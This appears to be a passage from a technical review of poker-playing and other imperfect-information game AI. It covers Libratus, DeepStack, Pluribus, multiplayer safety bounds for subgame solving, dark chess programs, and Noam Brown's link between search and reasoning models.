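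Baby Tartanian8 relied on action translation, so Libratus might have won simply by making bets that its opponent would misread. To check this, Brown and Sandholm limited Libratus to bets in Baby Tartanian8's abstraction. It still won by 59 ± 28, which suggests that most of the improvement came from playing the later rounds better.

### The professional match

The four professionals were Jason Les, Dong Kim, Daniel McAulay and Jimmy Chou, all specialists in the two-player game. They played Libratus at the Rivers Casino in Pittsburgh from 11 to 30 January 2017. Les and Kim had also played in a match there in 2015, when Carnegie Mellon's earlier program Claudico finished $732,713 in chips behind the human team (CNN, 2017). That match lasted 80,000 hands, which was too few to rule out luck. Sandholm and the players therefore agreed on 120,000 hands for the 2017 match, according to Spice's *Upping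 the Ante*, the university's preview of it.

The professionals also played in pairs to reduce the effect of luck. Each player in a pair received the cards that Libratus held against the other player. The two played in separate rooms so that they could not compare hands during play. Outside playing hours, the professionals studied Libratus together.

The players did not risk their own money, but they shared a $200,000 prize pool, from which each was guaranteed $20,000. The organisers divided the remaining $120,000 according to how much better each player did than the worst of the four, so everyone had a reason to keep playing well even when the team was far behind.

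Libratus finished $1,766,250 ahead, or 147 mbb/hand with a big blind of $100. It also beat each player individually. Brown and Sandholm calculated a p-value of 0.0002, assuming the hands were independent. The hands were not strictly independent, since both sides changed their play during the match, but Brown and Sandholm argue that a margin this large over 120,000 hands is decisive anyway. *Carnegie Mellon Artificial Intelligence Beats Chinese Poker Players* (Spice, 2017) reports that a version of Libratus beat six Chinese players by $792,327 over 36,000 hands in April 2017.

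All three modules worked together in the match, so the result cannot show how much each contributed. Sandholm credited all of them in an interview with Communications of the ACM. In *Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, Brown and Sandholm later called nested solving "the key breakthrough". The tests against Baby Tartanian8 support this, as does a change in the professionals' play. According to Carnegie Mellon University, they became more aggressive early in the hand as the match went on, which Sandholm took as an attempt to avoid the later rounds.

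The evidence for the overnight repairs is weaker. Chou said during the match that the program was getting better every day. Spice and Allen (2017), in *CMU Artificial Intelligence Is Tough Poker Player*, put Libratus's lead at $459,154 after nine days and 49,240 hands. That is 93 mbb/hand, compared with 185 over the rest of the match. But a p-value of 0.0002 implies a standard error of about 40 mbb/hand for the whole match, so luck could easily explain a difference of this size between the two parts. Tired or discouraged opponents could also explain it.

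The match does not measure exploitability either. The professionals had 20 days to search for weaknesses and found none large enough to win, but the strongest possible opponent might have found one.

### DeepStack

While Brown and Sandholm were building Libratus, researchers in Alberta and Prague, including two of the inventors of Maxmargin, developed DeepStack. It has no blueprint for the whole game. At every decision, it solves a subgame with a form of Resolving, chooses one action and discards the solution. Moravčík and colleagues call this continual re-solving.

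Between decisions, DeepStack keeps only two sets of numbers: the probability that it would hold each possible hand, given how it has played, and the value of each hand to the opponent, which becomes the alternative payoff in the next subgame. After it acts, DeepStack updates both sets from the solution it has just computed. When the dealer turns over new cards, DeepStack takes the opponent's values for those cards from the same solution and rules out hands that are no longer possible. It leaves both sets unchanged after the opponent acts. DeepStack doesn't need to translate unusual bets, because the next subgame starts from the actual pot.

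Solving from an early round to the end of the game would take far too long, so in the first two rounds DeepStack looks ahead only to the end of the current round and uses a neural network to estimate what follows. A chess program can estimate a position with a single number, but the value of a poker hand depends on which hands each player is likely to hold, and those probabilities change with every step of CFR. The network therefore takes the probabilities as input, along with the pot and the shared cards, and produces a value for every hand that either player might have. Moravčík and colleagues trained one network on 10 million random third-round situations and another on one million random second-round situations.

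DeepStack's developers prove that its exploitability is less than *k*₁*ε* + *k*₂/√*T* if the network's errors are smaller than *ε* and the solver runs *T* steps of CFR, where *k*₁ and *k*₂ are constants that depend on the game. As with Libratus, the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the estimates. It also assumes that the solver considers every legal bet. DeepStack considers only a few bet sizes so that it can play at human speed, so the theorem does not cover the program that played the matches. DeepStack took an average of three seconds per action on a single graphics card, while Libratus's solver used 50 nodes of a supercomputer for each game.

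Between 7 November and 12 December 2016, DeepStack played 33 professionals from 17 countries. Moravčík and colleagues asked each to play 3,000 hands and offered prizes of 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars to the top three. Only 11 finished. Over all 44,852 hands, DeepStack won 492 ± 220 mbb/hand. A statistical method that removes much of the luck from the cards and from DeepStack's random choices put its win rate at 486 ± 40. Of the 11 players who finished, DeepStack beat ten by a statistically significant margin and led the other by 70 ± 119.

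DeepStack won by more than three times Libratus's margin, but against very different opponents. Brown and Sandholm point out in the *Science* paper that DeepStack's opponents did not specialise in the two-player game. Most also played too few hands to qualify for a prize. Brown and Sandholm add that no one had shown DeepStack beating the best publicly available programs, while Libratus had beaten Baby Tartanian8 by a wide margin.

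Moravčík and colleagues consider such matches a poor guide to exploitability. They instead used local best response, a test in which an opponent knows the program's strategy and looks for the best immediate action, assuming that no one will bet again. The opponent's winnings are a lower limit on the program's exploitability. This opponent won up to 4,020 mbb/hand from the program Slumbot and 3,302 from Act1, although the two had finished within 20 mbb/hand of each other in direct play. It lost more than 350 mbb/hand to DeepStack in every version of the test they tried, but a more sophisticated opponent might still find serious weaknesses. Brown and Sandholm report no such test for Libratus, so there is no common measure of how exploitable the two programs are.

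The two teams also describe the order of events differently. In the NIPS paper, Brown and Sandholm write that DeepStack used a similar technique "following our study". They had posted a version of the paper online in 2016 and submitted it to a workshop that October, before DeepStack's trial began. Moravčík and colleagues write that Libratus's match was "subsequent to our study" and that its nested solving was similar but developed independently. In the *Science* paper, Brown and Sandholm also call the two methods independent and concurrent.

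*DeepStack becomes the first computer program to beat professional poker players* quotes an early abstract of the DeepStack paper that makes the same claim. Moravčík and colleagues left the word "first" out of the abstract they published in March 2017. Brown and Sandholm claim the first victory over top humans for Libratus. Both claims can be true, because DeepStack beat a broad group of professionals in late 2016 and Libratus beat leading specialists in January 2017.

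## Pluribus in 2019, and search under hidden information since

In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (2019), Brown and Sandholm describe Pluribus, a program that beat leading professionals at six-player no-limit hold'em. Its search was developed from Libratus's but left out the safe methods, whose guarantees hold only for two-player zero-sum games.

### What changes with six players

With three or more players, an equilibrium strategy no longer protects a player from losing on average. Brown and Sandholm illustrate one reason with the Lemonade Stand Game, in which each player picks a point on a ring and wants to be as far as possible from everyone else. Any even spacing of the players is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. If each player computes an equilibrium separately and takes a position from it, the players probably won't be evenly spaced.

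Equilibria are also much harder to compute in such games, and no one knows an efficient general algorithm for finding them. Brown and Sandholm therefore aimed for a program that consistently beat elite players, rather than one that met a particular definition of optimal play. They still used CFR to compute the blueprint. With six players, CFR's average strategy may not approach an equilibrium, but in the long run CFR performs as well on average as the best single fixed strategy would have done in hindsight.

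Each additional player also makes subgames exponentially larger. Libratus always solved to the end of the hand. Brown and Sandholm thought this was probably infeasible in the second betting round with more than three players, so Pluribus had to stop some searches early.

### Stopping the search early

A program that stops its search early has to estimate what follows. If it assumes the opponents will always continue the same way, it can make the rock-paper-scissors mistake again, because "always rock" looks as good as anything else until an opponent switches to paper.

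Brown and Sandholm thought a value network like DeepStack's would take too much computation for six players, because it requires solving huge numbers of subgames in advance. When Pluribus's search reaches its cut-off, each remaining player instead chooses among four strategies for the rest of the hand. One is the blueprint. The other three each multiply the blueprint's probability of a different action (folding, calling or raising) by five, then rescale the probabilities to add up to one. If the blueprint folds 10% of the time, calls 60% and raises 30%, the version biased towards folding folds about 36% of the time.

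The solver treats this choice as one more action in the game. A player may mix the four strategies but must use the same mix in all situations that the player cannot tell apart. If Pluribus bet only with its strongest hands, its simulated opponents could fold more often, which would make those bets less profitable. This favors including some bluffs.

Brown and Sandholm had used a similar method in an earlier two-player program, Modicum, in which only the opponent could choose among strategies. This gave the opponent too much power and made the program play defensively. Letting every player in Pluribus choose corrected the imbalance. They estimate that stopping the search early reduced computation and memory by a factor of at least 100,000, and call it the most important improvement that made six-player poker possible.

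Pluribus mostly followed its blueprint in the first betting round. It searched there only if an opponent's raise differed by more than $100 from every size in the blueprint and no more than four players remained. From the second round on, it always searched. A first-round search extended to the end of the round. If more than two players had entered the second round, a search there extended to the start of the third round or to just after the second raise, whichever came first. All other searches extended to the end of the hand.

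### A cautious form of unsafe search

Pluribus tracks how likely each player is to hold each of the 1,326 pairs of private cards. At the end of a betting round, it updates these probabilities by assuming that everyone followed the strategy it had computed for them. This is unsafe solving, because the opponents may have played differently.

Brown and Sandholm give two reasons for this choice. Careful unsafe search tended to do better than safe search in head-to-head play. It was also about four times faster, because the solver could ignore hands that a player would already have folded, and players in six-player poker fold most hands at their first opportunity.

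Pluribus starts every search at the beginning of the current betting round, even if several players have already acted. If an opponent makes a bet that the search left out, Pluribus adds it and solves again from the same starting point. Because each search covers the whole round, the solver can change the opponents' strategies even for decisions they have already made. This makes Pluribus less dependent on one assumption about how they have played since the round began, though it still relies on its assumptions about earlier rounds.

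Solving again can produce a strategy that conflicts with Pluribus's own past actions. Suppose two actions, A and B, are equally good. The first solution always plays A, so Pluribus plays A, but the second solution always plays B. Because the second solution never plays A, its strategy for the situation after A may make no sense. Pluribus therefore fixes the probabilities at decisions it has already made in the round, but only for the hand it actually holds. The solver can still change the opponents' strategies and Pluribus's strategy for every other hand it might have held.

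Brown and Sandholm also cite their 2017 experiments as evidence that unsafe search is usually hard to exploit when it begins after a chance event with many outcomes, such as a deal of shared cards. But unsafe search's worst failure in those experiments, in the large two-round game, also came when it began after such a deal, so starting there reduces the risk without putting a limit on it.

### The two trials

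In the first trial, one copy of Pluribus played 10,000 hands over 12 days against five professionals at a time. The organisers chose each day's players from a pool of 13 who had each won at least $1 million playing poker. The pool included all four of Libratus's opponents. The players used aliases, so they could follow each other's habits without knowing who was who, but they knew which player was Pluribus. They shared $50,000 according to their results. Pluribus won 47.7 mbb/hand, with a standard error of 25.0 (p = 0.028).

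In the second trial, two professionals, Chris Ferguson and Darren Elias, each played 5,000 hands alone against five copies of Pluribus. The copies did not know who their opponents were, so they could not cooperate against the human. Pluribus won an average of 32.7 mbb/hand, with a standard error of 14.9 (p = 0.014). Elias lost 40.2 mbb/hand and Ferguson lost 25.2, but Ferguson's loss was not statistically significant.

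Brown and Sandholm scored both trials with AIVAT, a method that estimates how much of each result came from luck in the cards and in Pluribus's own random choices, then subtracts that amount without biasing the average. AIVAT reduces the variance about ninefold, so 10,000 hands give roughly as much information as 90,000 would without it.

Both p-values come from one-tailed tests, which tested only whether Pluribus was winning. The two-sided 95% confidence interval is about −1 to 97 mbb/hand for the first trial and about 3 to 62 for the second. Together the trials are good evidence that Pluribus was the stronger player, but the size of its advantage is very uncertain. They also give little information about how it would fare against opponents with months to look for weaknesses.

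Pluribus needed far less computing power than Libratus. Its blueprint took 12,400 core hours to compute, compared with about 6 million for Libratus's. The computation ran for eight days on one 64-core server and would have cost about $144 at 2019 cloud prices. During play, Pluribus ran on two processors, while Libratus used 100. Pluribus averaged 20 seconds per hand against copies of itself. Its blueprint was also much coarser, with hands sorted into only 200 groups in each round after the first, whereas Libratus used more than a million in each of the last two. Pluribus could use so few groups because its search treated every hand separately in the current round.

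Brown and Sandholm published pseudocode but kept the program private, because people play poker for money. Most of the code came from Sandholm's laboratory at Carnegie Mellon, which had licensed it exclusively to Strategic Machine and Strategy Robot, two companies in which both authors had a stake. The US Army Research Office helped fund the project.

### A safety check for more than two players

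The safety proofs for two players rely on one player's gain being the other's loss. With three players, money can also move between the opponents. Li and Huang give an example in which Player 1 changes strategy so that Player 2 pays Player 1 $1 and Player 1 pays Player 3 $1, which leaves Player 1's earnings unchanged. The most Player 2 can earn is also unchanged, because Player 2 can still avoid the payment by choosing another action. But Player 2 now has a reason to switch. A check on Player 2's best possible result would miss this change, which shows up only in Player 3's winnings.

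Li and Huang therefore consider everyone's strategies together. They measure the best-response gap, which is the most any single player could gain by changing strategy alone. They prove that re-solving a subgame for one player increases this gap by at most the sum of four amounts. The first is the value the player could have earned in the subgame but did not earn under the blueprint. The second is how far the new strategy falls short of the best reply to the blueprint. The third is what each opponent could gain in the subgame beyond their value under the blueprint. The fourth accounts for changes in the players' combined winnings, which can occur in poker only if the house takes a share of the pot.

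A program can calculate this bound after solving and keep the blueprint if the bound is too high. Li and Huang tested a slightly tighter version on three-player Leduc hold'em and on Kuhn poker, an even smaller game in which each player gets one card. They called a new strategy harmful if it raised the gap by more than 2% of the ante, and used the same threshold for the bound.

| Solving method | Kuhn: harmful | Kuhn: accepted by check | Leduc: harmful | Leduc: accepted by check |
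|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best reply to the blueprint | 80% | 5% | 12% | 80% |
| Resolving | 29% | 41% | 2% | 86% |
| Resolving, weighted by all players' past play | 20% | 43% | 2% | 87% |

The check caught every harmful strategy. It also rejected many harmless ones, especially in Kuhn poker, where 71% of Resolving's strategies were harmless but only 41% passed. The third method weights hands by how likely every player was to reach the subgame with them, as Pluribus does. It still produced harmful strategies in a fifth of the Kuhn cases.

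These are toy games, and the computation grows quickly. In six-player Kuhn poker, with only seven cards, Resolving took a median of 170 minutes and the check about 27 seconds. Directly measuring the effect on the whole game took about as long as the check, so the check should save time mainly when the subgame is a small part of the game.

Li and Huang suggest adding the check to programs like Pluribus, but their theorem assumes that the search runs to the end of the game, so it does not cover the searches that Pluribus cut short. They call extending the theorem to such searches the main open problem. Even with a gap of zero, a player could lose money if several opponents changed their strategies at once.

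### From poker to Fog of War chess

Poker is also convenient because players see every bet and every shared card. Only the private cards are hidden, and two-player hold'em has at most about 1.6 million ways to deal them, so a program can list every possible deal when it builds a subgame.

In Fog of War chess, also called dark chess, players see only the squares their pieces can move to, and win by capturing the king. The usual way to build a subgame is to start with every position consistent with the program's observations, add every position the opponent might consider possible in each of those cases, and so on. The result can contain 10^18 positions.

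In *Subgame solving without common knowledge* (2021), Zhang and Sandholm stop this process early. In the version they studied most closely, the program re-solves its strategy only for the situations consistent with what it has observed, and assumes it will follow the blueprint in all others. This makes the subgame much smaller, but the method is not safe.

Their counterexample is a game in which Player 1 privately receives a number and then both players choose heads or tails. Player 2 wins if the choices match. Suppose there are 100 possible numbers and Player 1's blueprint chooses heads 52% of the time, whatever the number. When Player 1 receives a 7, the solver holds the strategy for the other 99 numbers fixed. The best way to offset their slight excess of heads is to choose tails every time with a 7. But the solver does this for every number, so Player 1 always chooses tails and Player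 2 can win every time.

Zhang and Sandholm prove that the method is safe again if the program adds each new solution to its blueprint and uses it only in later games. Restricting which situations the program may re-solve also restores safety. Without such restrictions, a weaker guarantee holds if the blueprint is already an exact equilibrium. An opponent can then exploit the new strategy only by leaving equilibrium play, which makes the opponent exploitable too. The unrestricted method reduced exploitability in all nine of the standard small games and variants they tried, but increased it more than sevenfold in a game they had modeled on the counterexample.

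Their first dark chess program, from 2021, lost 9–1 to the top-rated human. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* reports that its successor, Obscuro, beat a later number one 16–4, won 97 of 100 completed games against weaker human players, and scored 85% against the 2021 program. Obscuro can revise its strategy in some neighbouring situations where the 2021 program held it fixed.

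Obscuro has no blueprint. It keeps a list of all possible positions, often up to a million, and samples at most a few hundred to search on each move. It then alternates between solving the current tree and adding promising positions to it. This approach comes from Student of Games (2023), which plays games with and without hidden information. Obscuro evaluates positions at the edge of the tree with Stockfish, an ordinary chess program that assumes both players can see the whole board. This is not theoretically sound, and the paper suggests Pluribus's choice of continuations as a possible improvement.

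More thinking time helped Obscuro, but with diminishing returns. It scored 56% against a copy of itself when it had an eighth of a second per move and the copy had half that, and 52% when it had 16 seconds and the copy had eight.

### Search with neural networks

ReBeL, which Brown and three colleagues introduced in 2020, combined search with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves through trial and error. The August 2026 paper by Kubicek and colleagues uses reinforcement learning for the search itself. Their program continues training its network on the subgame it has reached, then restores the original network after each game. A second network generates hidden situations that might have led to that subgame, so the program does not have to list them all.

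They tested this on a large version of Battleship against an opponent that spent the same extra time training on the whole game. The program that trained on its current subgame won more than 80% of the time. All their methods also gained more than the one used by Ataraxos, a program that plays the board game Stratego at a superhuman level and simulates only one training step at each decision.

To limit the damage from unsafe search, Kubicek and colleagues penalise the network for moving away from the blueprint. They prove that this bounds the increase in exploitability when the program solves the whole game, but exploitability in the full game can exceed the bound when the program solves only a subgame.

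Unsafe search often did better than Resolving in their larger games, which they suspect is partly because their version of Resolving slows down learning. The January 2026 study of trembles by Kubíček and colleagues also compared the methods head to head, using searches that stopped early. Unsafe solving did well in Goofspiel and poorly in Liar's dice, while Maxmargin did the opposite. Resolving with trembles based on the blueprint did well in both. The practical advantage of unsafe search that Brown and Sandholm relied on in 2019 therefore seems to depend on the game and on how well the safe alternative works.

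### Brown on poker and reasoning models

Brown has since connected search in poker to reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem before answering. In a TED talk transcribed by VoiceTube, he recalled that the team's early program played almost a trillion hands over about three months to prepare for a match against professionals. During the match, it spent about 10 milliseconds on each decision, however difficult. The professionals had played perhaps 10 million hands in their lives, but they stopped to think about hard decisions.

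Brown was already applying this idea to language models in Imbue's 2023 podcast interview *Noam Brown, FAIR*. Brown told Imbue that researchers were putting great emphasis on larger models and more training, but that the cost of running a model was "still fixed". Brown later worked on OpenAI's reasoning model o1, according to Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*.

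Reasoning models, like Libratus and Pluribus, use extra computation on the problem at hand, but they use it to generate intermediate steps rather than to solve a subgame. In *RL for LLMs*, a set of slides for a Stanford course, Brown (2026) says that the annual computer poker competition had become a contest to build larger models. The slides then turn to Claudico's defeat in 2015. They present reasoning models as a way to scale the computation used for each answer as well as for training.
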